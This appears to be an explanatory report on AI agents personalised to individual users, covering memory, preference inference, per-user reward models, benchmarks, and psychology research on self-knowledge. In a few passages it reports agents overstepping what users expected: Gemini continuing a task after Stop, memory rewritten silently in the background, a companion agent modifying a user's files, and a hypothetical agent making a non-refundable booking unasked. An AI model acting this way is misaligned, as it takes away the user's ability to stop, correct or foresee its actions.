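# AI agents fitted to individual users: effects on control and predictability

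## What does it mean to fit an AI agent to one user?

Fitting an AI agent to one user means adjusting it to that user through settings the user chooses, through learning from the user, or both. A personalised agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as sending an email or buying a ticket, and acts differently for different people because of the information it holds about each of them. Most such agents use a large language model, the kind of model that produces a chatbot's text, connected to tools such as a browser, the user's mailbox and calendar, and a way to pay. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends.

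*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a personalised agent from an ordinary one by adding a term for the user's preferences to the agent's policy. An ordinary agent follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$, a rule for selecting an action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the state of the outside world $s_t$ (such as the request or a newly loaded web page) and the agent's own working state $h_t$ (such as retrieved notes or unfinished reasoning). A personalised agent follows $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, where $p_u$ represents the preferences of user $u$. Identically worded requests from two people can therefore have different outcomes. Systems build $p_u$ from users' explicit statements and from inferences about their behaviour. Explicit statements carry more information, but users make few of them, so in practice systems rely heavily on inference.

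The user model is everything the system holds or infers about a user and uses to decide how to act. It includes preferences, as well as facts such as a home address or a colleague's name if they affect what the agent does. Memory is the part of the user model that the system stores from earlier interactions and uses in later ones. A memory entry may record what the user said or what the software concluded. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the source code of twelve open-source agents and agent components and finds both practices. GAIA, an assistant, accepts the user's own statements as evidence about the user and excludes the assistant's claims. Miru, a companion app, also stores impressions that the model forms from dialogue. A user cannot tell from a fluent reply which kind of entry the agent used.

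Chatbots can have user models too, but with an agent, the user may see a mistake only after the agent has acted on it. A chatbot with a wrong model of its user writes an unsuitable paragraph, which the user can ignore, while an agent with the same model might buy the wrong ticket. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* adds two further differences: agents can run on schedules or triggers, when nobody is watching, and they keep a long-running profile, so an old entry can affect a new action. An agent's user model also has to settle more details. "Get me to Lisbon on Thursday" leaves open the departure time, the airport, the fare and the seat. A chatbot can list options, but an agent that is going to book has to choose every one of these.

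Suppose a traveller has an agent that books her trips and answers her mail, services that current products offer. She took a morning flight on nine of her last ten trips. Now a client writes to ask for a meeting in another city. A chatbot could suggest the 7 a.m. flight and let her decide. An agent with enough permission could buy the seat and confirm the meeting before she has opened the client's message.

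### The agents in use in late 2026

Meta launched Muse, probably the most prominent of these products, in September 2026. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and people talk to it in an app or through WhatsApp. It draws on its conversations with the user and on the accounts they connect, typically email, calendar and shopping. Meta connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically for people who keep those accounts together, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Muse can also act on details the user mentioned only once. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it takes a friend's dietary restriction into account before sending dinner invitations.

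Google's counterpart is Gemini Spark, which came out in May 2026. UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode* reports that Google has since renamed it Tasks in Gemini and made it free in six countries. Its sources include connected apps, past chats, location and websites where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. In an example from Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, the writer asked for a service appointment for "our minivan" at one of the two nearest dealerships, on a Friday morning. The writer specified neither the car nor the address, so Gemini took both from stored personal details, phoned the dealerships and put an appointment in a free slot in the calendar. This is Google's own account of a successful case, but it shows how much of a short request the user model can fill in.

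OpenClaw is older, free and open-source. It first appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer, and uses an outside model for the language work. It stores much of its user model in ordinary text files that anyone with access to the machine can read. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* describes Muse as modelled on OpenClaw. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* also places OpenAI's Dots, Apple's redesigned Siri and the start-up Instinct in this field. Anthropic's Duet can check a user's inbox and calendar every few hours and contact them only when something needs attention or approval.

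### Manner, choices and authority

"Personalising" an AI agent can mean fitting at least three things to the user: its manner (tone, response length, name and voice), its choices (such as which flight, reply or phone charger to pick), and its authority (what it may do without asking).

Muse has all three. Users give it a name, a look and a personality, and it remembers "how you like things done" (Meta, *Introducing Muse in the UK*, 2026). They can also give it authority by approving some kinds of step in advance for a period they choose, but they must approve every purchase separately. Google's version has a spending cap and an "Always allow" setting for routine actions, such as adding cereal to a grocery order.

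Not everyone separates manner, choices and authority. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes one file for who the user is and another for operating rules, but a third file covers "persona, tone, and boundaries", so it mixes manner with limits. Xu and colleagues sort preferences into behavioural ones (tone, reasoning style) and topical ones (interests, likes and dislikes), which correspond roughly to manner and choices. Their scheme has no category for authority, and it probably should, because an agent's authority determines how much harm a bad choice can do. The traveller loses a few seconds if her agent proposes the wrong flight, but she loses the fare if it buys that flight.

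Evidence about one of the three is also weak evidence about the others. An agent that writes email exactly as the traveller would has matched her manner, but it may still pick bad flights. Her nine morning departures are evidence about her choices, but not about whether she wants anyone to buy tickets without checking with her first.

Agent independence is how much an agent does without asking. Many papers call this the agent's autonomy, which is easily confused with personal autonomy, a person's capacity to form, revise and act on their own aims. "Autonomy" by itself is best kept for the person. Whether more agent independence gives a user more or less autonomy is an open question, and using the same word for both makes it harder to ask.

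### Adaptable and adaptive systems

Researchers in human–computer interaction distinguish adaptable systems from adaptive ones. The user changes an adaptable system's behaviour by choosing options, which the system then follows. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour based on its user model. If the traveller enters the rule "flights before 10 a.m.", her agent is adaptable in that respect. It is adaptive if it starts favouring morning flights after analysing her past bookings.

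A user can read her own settings, but people rarely go back to edit them, so the settings become outdated. Learning keeps up better with changes in her life, but she may not be able to work out why the agent now behaves as it does. Both methods can produce a mismatch, a difference between the user model and what the user now wants. If the traveller has a new baby and can no longer leave the house at five, her old rule is immediately wrong. The pattern in her bookings is wrong too, at least until enough new trips outweigh the old ones.

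Real products mix the two, sometimes within one file. An OpenClaw user can rewrite the file that describes her, but NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes the same file as holding facts "the agent learns about you", so the agent contributes to it too. Feng and colleagues found that OpenClaw also has an optional background job, called dreaming, which consolidates recently recalled material into a long-term memory file without notifying the user. So a user who can edit her files may not know what they currently contain.

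An agent's authority currently seems to be more adaptable (changed by the user) than adaptive (changed by the agent). Meta and Google both let users decide whether to grant permission in advance, and neither describes an agent that gives itself more freedom after several correct guesses. Some limits can't be fitted to the user. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic bars Duet from trading stocks or moving money between accounts, even when the user approves.

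### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People sometimes speak of an agent as calibrated to its user, in the way that a technician calibrates a scale. That is just fitting under another name. In statistics and machine learning the word has a separate meaning. A forecaster has calibrated confidence when its stated certainty matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every level } c.$$

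Suppose the traveller's agent is 90% confident that she wants a morning flight. Its confidence is calibrated if about nine in ten of all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence turn out to be true, so a single trip cannot show whether it is calibrated.

An agent can be fitted to a user or well calibrated without being both. An agent that knows nothing about the traveller and relies on the share of all passengers who fly in the morning can be perfectly calibrated across many passengers, but it isn't fitted to her. An agent that has processed all ten of her trips, nine of them in the morning, and reports 99% certainty that she wants to leave in the morning is fitted to her but very likely overconfident, because ten trips is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives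 $(9+1)/(10+2)$, or about 83%.

Calibrated confidence gives an agent a sensible basis for deciding when to check with the user. The traveller can use it to predict how often the agent will be wrong, but not which trips it will get wrong.

### Control and predictability

Effective control is the user's actual ability to direct, stop, correct or undo what the agent does. Perceived control is how much control the user feels, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The two can differ in ordinary use. According to Google, pressing Stop in the Chrome side panel halts Gemini's web browsing, but Gemini then tries to continue the task, possibly in a remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user must press another Stop button in the Spark text box. Someone who presses only the first button may feel fully in control while the task continues. Google also warns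 that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

Part of the gap comes from how developers implement limits. Feng and colleagues distinguish limits that program code enforces from limits that exist only as instructions to the model. In the assistant Sentient, code holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA's instructions tell the model to end a mistakenly triggered background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. Users can't tell the two kinds of limit apart until the model fails to follow an instruction. The researchers read the code but did not run the systems, so they cannot say how often that happens. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. One restricted her agent to read-only access, but only after it had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging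 connection.

Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what the agent will do in a given situation. The same agent can be predictable to its user but not to its developer. A user who wrote her own rules for OpenClaw and knows what is in her inbox may have a fair idea of what it will do tomorrow, but the programmers who maintain OpenClaw haven't seen her rules or her inbox. Meta has announced a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that, in Meta's words, "not even Meta can access it". This is good for privacy, but Meta could not inspect the user model to predict what a particular user's Muse will do next.

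A developer may also be able to predict the agent's behavior when the user cannot. A developer who can see the code, the instructions and the stored user model could run a copy of the agent on a test request and watch the result. The user may not know that a background job rewrote part of her user model overnight, and sees only that the agent responds differently from the day before.

Suppose that months ago the traveller approved bookings and replies in advance, and has since forgotten doing so. Her client's message arrives while she is asleep. The agent buys a non-refundable seat on the 7 a.m. flight and writes back to accept the meeting. When she wakes up, she sees that the agent booked the flight she would have picked herself.

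The agent guessed right, but the user could not have predicted the night before that it would buy the seat instead of proposing it, or that it would commit her to the meeting. She had no chance to stop it, and she cannot get the fare back. A much simpler agent that always lists the three cheapest flights and waits would be easy to predict and stop, but it would often list flights she doesn't want. If she filled out a questionnaire that morning, she might well give the first agent the higher score for control.

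## How is an agent fitted to a person?

Developers have four main ways to fit an agent to one person. They can give the model written instructions, give it a memory of earlier conversations, infer preferences from the person's behaviour, or train part of the system on that person's data. The choice matters for effective control because it determines whether a user can find the cause of the agent's behaviour and how long it takes her to change it.

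### Written instructions and profiles

The simplest method is to write the preferences into the model's context, the text it processes to produce a response. Suppose the traveller types, "No flights before 10 a.m. Aisle seat. Ask me before spending more than £200." The software saves these lines and, each time she makes a request, sends them to the model along with the request and the developer's instructions. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same.

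*It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), distinguishes such free text from account settings like age, language and location. Software can paste a setting into the prompt, but it can also use it to filter the model's output or block access to data. So the traveller's £200 limit is only an instruction to the model when typed as free text, but program code can enforce it if it is entered in a settings menu.

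She can read, change or delete anything she wrote. The model receives the new wording with her next request, or at the start of her next session if the product loads her profile only then. As with every method of fitting, a correction changes only what the agent does from then on. If she adds the 10 a.m. rule on Tuesday, she still has the 7 a.m. ticket the agent bought on Monday.

Even a complete and accurate profile would not guarantee that the agent follows it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ordering deliveries, arranging shop purchases and booking travel for 56 simulated users, who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. Agents normally have to work out each user's preferences from past conversations and activity logs, but in one experiment the researchers gave them the correct preferences for each task. DeepSeek's models still averaged 52.7 out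 of 100 and Anthropic's Claude models 51.2, and most other model families scored below 50. Some of those failures probably came from mishandled tools. But when the researchers analysed errors by DeepSeek's models in the ordinary version of the test, most concerned preferences. Agents often picked a popular or highly rated item instead of one that suited the user.

### Memory

Most people won't write a full profile, so a memory system writes one for them. The technique grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, which dates from 2020 and lets a model look up documents while it answers. *AdaptArena* (2026) describes how research on personalised agents has since moved from explicit profiles towards retrieval and long-term memory. A typical system works like this:

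1. **Extraction.** After a conversation, a model processes the transcript and writes short notes, such as "has a bad knee, prefers aisle seats".
2. **Storage.** The software saves each note, often with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. **Updating.** When new notes arrive, the system adds them, merges them with old ones or replaces what they contradict.
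4. **Retrieval.** When the user makes a request, the software computes an embedding for the request and selects the notes closest to it.
5. **Insertion.** The software pastes those notes into the prompt, and the model acts on them.

Chen and colleagues reduce this to two operations. Before task $i$, the system updates its memory $M$ with the new interaction history $H_i$. During the task, it picks each action $a_t$ using its current observation $o_t$ and whatever it retrieves for the request $q_i$:

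$$M_i = \text{UPDATE}(M_{i-1}, H_i), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid \text{RETRIEVE}(M_i, q_i),\, o_t).$$

The agent acts only on the part of the memory that it retrieves. A request for "a flight to Lisbon on Thursday" has little in common with a note about a knee, so a similarity search may well miss the note.

Notes also lose information. In VitaBench 2.0, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.503 when it received the user's whole history, 0.454 when it managed its own notes, and 0.430 when it retrieved stored records by similarity. The five best configurations all did worse with either kind of memory. Some weaker models did better. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, went from 0.140 with the whole history to 0.231 with its own notes. This may be because notes help a model that cannot handle a long raw history, while a stronger model loses whatever the notes leave out.

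*Leto* (2026) presents a memory system of the same name and measures separately whether a stored preference reaches the prompt and whether the model then follows it. On PrefEval, a test of whether models respect stated preferences, Leto put the relevant preference into the prompt 84% of the time, compared with 12% to 69% for the other memory systems. When the preference reached the prompt, the model followed it 64% of the time. Multiplying these rates shows that even with the best of these systems, a stored preference shaped the answer only about 54% of the time.

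A user can learn only a limited amount by reading her memories. Sampson and Bogen report that ChatGPT shows users its stored memories, and that both ChatGPT and Gemini let them delete specific ones, turn off chat history or delete the logs. A deletion should take effect at the next retrieval, but it may not last if the original conversation is still in the log, because a later extraction could produce the same note again. Merged notes are harder to correct. If the software has condensed six conversations into "prefers early starts", the user can delete the conclusion but may not be able to tell which remark led to it.

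### Inference from behaviour

An agent can learn about a user from behaviour, which reveals things that people never mention in conversation. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1993 work on learning interface agents, but agents can now observe more. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for phone agents, the agent has to infer preferences from a log of the user's actions on the phone, each with a time and location. *AdaptArena* also describes General User Models, a 2025 design that infers what a user knows and prefers by observing her computer use.

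The software records events, looks for a pattern, and uses the pattern as a default, as with the traveller's morning flights. Edits are especially informative because they contain a comparison. If the agent drafts "Dear Ms Okafor" and the traveller changes it to "Hi Ngozi", she has shown that she prefers the second greeting, at least for this recipient. It is difficult to know whether behaviour like this reveals what people actually want.

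Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested inference on the logs of real shoppers in *APeB*. They collected 5,648 sessions from a video platform with a built-in shop. In each session, the shopper looked at many similar products before buying one. A model received the shopper's search, some of their history and about 14 candidate products, and had to rank the purchased product first. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

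Given a vague early search such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), GPT-5.2 ranked the right product first in 23.8% of cases without any history and in 25.6% with 60 past records. With the shopper's last and most specific search, such as "oversized long-sleeve", the same records raised its score from 33.4% to 37.4%. A few more words from the shopper therefore helped far more than weeks of their behaviour did. When GPT-5.2 could also look up further records and product details, it reached 43.3%. UniSAR, a specialised model trained on such records, went from 14.1% to 25.9% on vague searches when it received the history, so the history contains useful information that the language models mostly failed to use. They were good at finding the right type of product, since GPT-5.2 scored 95.9% when the researchers replaced the alternatives with random products. Yang and colleagues selected sessions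 with a lot of browsing, so these figures probably understate how well inference works for routine purchases.

Ning and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.8-27B on choices that could be inferred from the user's history. Giving it the 50 most relevant events raised the share it got right from 35% to 63%, and the full log of 3,051 events brought no further improvement. But with more history the model also asked fewer questions, even about details that no history could provide. The share of those details it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

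Inferred preferences are harder for a user to correct than written ones. Sampson and Bogen note that software often compresses behaviour into a string of numbers, which makes it difficult to tell what it has captured, let alone show it to the user or put it under her control. If she cannot edit the conclusion, she has to supply new evidence. Suppose the traveller's agent estimates the chance that she wants a morning flight with Laplace's rule, and she now books only afternoon flights. After $n$ of them, the estimate is

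$$\frac{9+1}{10+n+2} = \frac{10}{12+n},$$

which falls below one half only when $n = 9$. If she flies once a month, the correction takes nine months. A developer could make the agent use only her last five trips, and then three afternoon flights would be enough, but so would three unusual trips that she never means to repeat.

A user can also tell the agent what she wants, which should work immediately. Ning and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which the user's instruction contradicted her habits, such as requesting a premium ride when she usually takes a cheap one. Agents made the right personal choices less often on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, but 11 tasks are too few to estimate how much less often.

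### Training for one user

Instead of describing the user in text, a developer can train something on her data. One option is a personal reward model, which gives each possible response or action a score for how much this user would like it. The training data are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer than to grade each one. The standard formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

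$$P(\text{user } u \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = s\big(r_u(a) - r_u(b)\big), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_u(a)$ is the score of option $a$ for user $u$, and $s$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If $a$ scores 2.0 and $b$ scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that the user picks $a$ over $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts.

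The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback uses one reward function $r$ for everybody, which averages away disagreements. Training a separate function for each person avoids this but needs far more comparisons than one person will make. Much recent work therefore borrows from other users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write a user's reward as a weighted sum:

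$$r_u(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(a).$$

Each $\phi_j$ is a base reward function, which scores an option on one dimension in the same way for all users. The weight $\lambda_{u,j}$ is how much user $u$ cares about that dimension. Suppose there are two dimensions, brevity and formality, and the agent has drafted two replies to the traveller's client. Reply $a$ is short and fairly formal (1.0 and 0.5), while reply $b$ is long and very formal (0 and 1.0). The traveller's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 1.0 for formality, so her score for $a$ is $1.5 \times 1.0 + 1.0 \times 0.5 = 2.0$ and her score for $b$ is 1.0. These scores give the 0.73 above. A colleague with weights of 0.2 and 1.5 would score the same replies 0.95 and 1.5, and prefer $a$ with a probability of about 0.37.

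The base functions are learned from many users' comparisons, which fill the gaps in the traveller's own data. They already capture what makes a reply formal, so only two numbers about her are still unknown. The learned dimensions can also combine preferences that tend to occur together. If most people who like short replies also like informal ones, one dimension may cover both. Choosing a short reply would then raise the predicted score of informal replies for her too, although she has expressed no view on formality. That prediction will be wrong if, unlike most of those users, she likes her emails short and formal.

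To fit a new user, the system of Shenfeld and colleagues keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only her weights on them, as *LoRe* (2025) does. The system shows her pairs of responses, chosen so that each answer removes as much uncertainty as possible, and needs about 10 to 20 answers. With pairs chosen this way, 15 answers worked as well as more than 40 answers to random pairs. The system then generates responses that score highly on her personal reward, without changing the language model's own weights.

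Shenfeld and colleagues tried this with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons for fitting and then, without being told, 15 more between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In another test, responses based on instructions that people had written for themselves beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, against 80.2% for the reward method after ten answers. This suggests that a few well-chosen comparisons can work better than a self-description, but language models playing the users judged the responses in that test, so the result needs confirming with real people.

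A personal reward model seems to predict real users' choices modestly better than a shared one. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, predicted which of two chatbot answers a new user would prefer, given 12 earlier comparisons by that user. Their personal model was right 81.0% of the time and a shared model 78.1%, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. For summaries of Reddit posts, where there was more data from other users, the figures were 70.1% and 64.3%. Two older personal methods scored 61.9% and 58.4% on the chatbot answers, well below the shared model, although they ran on smaller language models.

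The other option is to train a small set of added weights for each user. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), dates from 2021. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of the language model and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers rather than 16.8 million. A later method, OPPU, trains one adapter per user and reuses it for all of that user's requests (*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, 2026). Training each adapter separately is slow and scales badly, according to *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025). That paper, like some later research, instead uses a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs a user's adapter directly from that user's data.

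A user can read very little of this. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their learned dimensions, and it produced sensible names for some of them, such as "Informal vs. Formal". An app could show these dimensions to the user as sliders. The numbers in an adapter have no such meaning, so she could only remove the whole adapter or have the developer retrain it on different data. A hypernetwork would shorten the wait by generating a new adapter as soon as she corrects her records. Few users face this problem yet. Sampson and Bogen wrote in 2025 that developers mostly fine-tune models for groups or fields of work, not for individuals.

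### What the user can inspect and reverse

| Method | What she can read | How she can edit it | How she can reverse it | When a correction takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | All of her own text, but often not the developer's | Rewrite any line | Delete the line | Next request or session |
| Memory | Stored notes, if the product shows them | Delete notes, and in some products rewrite them | Delete the notes and the conversations behind them | Next retrieval, though a deleted note may return |
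| Inference from behaviour | Often nothing, or a summary | Behave differently, or state a rule | Clear the history, if the product allows it | After enough new behaviour, or at once if a stated rule takes priority |
| Personal reward model | A few weights, some with labels | Make more comparisons | Reset the weights | Gradually, as new answers outweigh old ones |
| Added weights | Nothing meaningful | Change the data and retrain | Remove the whole adapter | After retraining |

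These delays come from how the methods work, and a particular product may be slower. Combining methods also makes a correction less reliable, because the agent can learn the same preference from several sources. The traveller may delete the note "likes early flights", as the product instructs, and still get early flights because the agent infers the same preference from her booking history.

### How well current agents do

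In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can infer how a user wants them to interact: how often to ask for confirmation, how much to explain, how quickly to proceed and what to do after an error. They defined 31 preference settings across 14 attributes and gave each simulated user one setting, which the user expressed only through behaviour in the conversation. Four models worked through 283 samples in two conditions, one with some earlier interaction and an instruction to infer the user's preferences from it, and one with neither.

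With the history and the instruction, the average score for matching the user's preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a scale of 1 to 5, a gain of 18.5%. Scores for the user's overall experience rose by 7.6%, and the models used their tools slightly more accurately. The gains varied a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash's preference score rose from 3.14 to 4.15, while Kimi K2's rose only from 3.32 to 3.46. Models adapted best to preferences about transparency and less well to those about strategy and initiative, which are most closely related to how independently the agent acts.

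The experiment doesn't show how much the history and the instruction to pay attention to preferences each contributed to the gain, since the models always received both or neither. The four models tested also served as the judges. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their scores for preference matching correlated well with the models' scores (0.75), so the judging was probably reasonable. But the scores measure how an interaction looks to an observer, which may differ from how much control a real user had.

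The benchmark by Ning and colleagues is probably the strongest 2026 test of personalised action, because agents have to operate working apps and the researchers recorded where the agent should get each detail missing from a request. It has 130 tasks across 26 simulated iPhone apps, all for one fictional user, Jordan Avery. A typical request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can infer the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and number of guests.

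| Model | Required actions completed | Inferable choices correct | Choices that required asking correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
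| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% |

The best agent could nearly always make a reservation, but it fully satisfied the user less than half the time. Part of the gap arises because a task has about five criteria on average, and failing any one of them fails the task. Most of the rest arises because agents didn't ask enough questions. No agent asked for more than 44% of the details that only the user could supply. One agent booked a round trip for the dates the app had already filled in, without considering whether they needed to be settled. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to look for gaps and ask about them before starting raised its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%, but more than half of the questions it then asked were unnecessary.

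The test is harder than ordinary life in one way, because real users often want the app's default. The researchers chose answers that differed from the defaults where possible, so that an agent could not succeed by accepting the defaults. The test is also easier in one way, because the researchers adjusted Jordan's data wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Real people's histories contain a lot of such evidence.

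Agents are also inconsistent. For *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) generated message and calendar logs for 100 fictional people. They asked models questions about these people and what to do when a request conflicted with something like a health condition. A high-performing model scored 75.5% overall but got full credit in all three runs on only 34.7% of the questions. Part of that gap exists because the second figure counts partly correct answers as failures. In VitaBench 2.0, with the user's full history available and the model's randomness setting at zero, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and 34% every time.

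## How much does this depend on users knowing what they want?

A personalised agent relies on its user's self-knowledge in three ways. She uses it to state her preferences, either in an instruction or in answer to a question. She uses it to judge whether the agent has guessed right, when she approves a booking or reads a stored note. She also uses it to predict what she will want later, when she gives the agent permission in advance. If the agent learns from her behaviour, she doesn't have to state as many preferences, but she still has to notice its mistakes.

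Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing how well people report their preferences and recognise their own choices. People do better than the most famous experiments suggest, but many of their errors come from ordered lists, quick approvals and questions about price, all of which agents use constantly.

### Reporting one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against self-knowledge. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

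In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide".

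Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by applying a plausible theory of what influences such choices, not by observing what influenced that one. They had 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted nearly the same effect, so their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports.

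These studies show that such errors are easy to produce, but not how common they are, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also expected people to report accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as price is for someone buying a flight. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far, according to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*.

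*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how they make more ordinary choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated each person's actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, but 0.57 when people chose between films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40% of these participants did, so those studies probably underestimated people's self-awareness.

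In the same study, the researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participant. An agent that watches its user is in a similar position, although a statistical model can do better than a human observer if it has enough clean data. The study's model had 100 choices between options designed for the purpose, while the traveller's agent has ten trips.

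In Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices with 471 participants, people did much worse. Only 12.9% named the attribute that had weighed most in their choices, when a random guess among the nine attributes would succeed about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, very few for estimating nine weights, so many of the apparent errors may come from the estimates. I trust the larger set of choices more. The traveller can probably tell her agent correctly that price matters more to her than the airline does, but probably not how often she picks whichever flight is listed first.

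### Noticing a wrong choice

Studies that compare groups, like the one with the stockings, can't show which individual was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got round this with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

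Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every form of detection, including those from later interviews, the figure was at most 26%. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so some trace of the real choice had survived. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented this "choice blindness" as a way to resume the research that Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

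Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite or embarrassed to mention it. The effect also isn't limited to photographs of strangers, which people may not care much about. Hall (2010) found it with the taste and smell of consumer goods. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss the swap even when researchers account for attention and engagement with the task.

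A flight is easier to check than a face, because the traveller can compare the date and city with her request. She would surely notice a ticket to the wrong country. She might not notice that the agent had booked her second choice of two similar flights, and if asked, she might give good reasons for preferring the one it booked. An agent being fitted to her may treat her approval as evidence about her preferences, so if she approves a wrong guess without noticing, the agent becomes more confident in the mistake.

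### Preferences that form during the choice

In the cases so far, the user has a preference but fails to report or recognise it. Sometimes the user may have no settled preference until someone asks for one.

A person who prefers one of two bets should choose it and also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people often do one without the other. A typical pair looked like this:

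- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between such bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and not lowering it enough, whereas they have no such starting point when choosing between two bets.

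The students gambled with imaginary money, but the effect also appeared with real money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a repeat of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with 44 players who used their own money. When players had chosen the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the riskier one higher 81% of the time. People did not necessarily mind the contradiction. One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic had chosen one bet three times and priced the other higher three times, and said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

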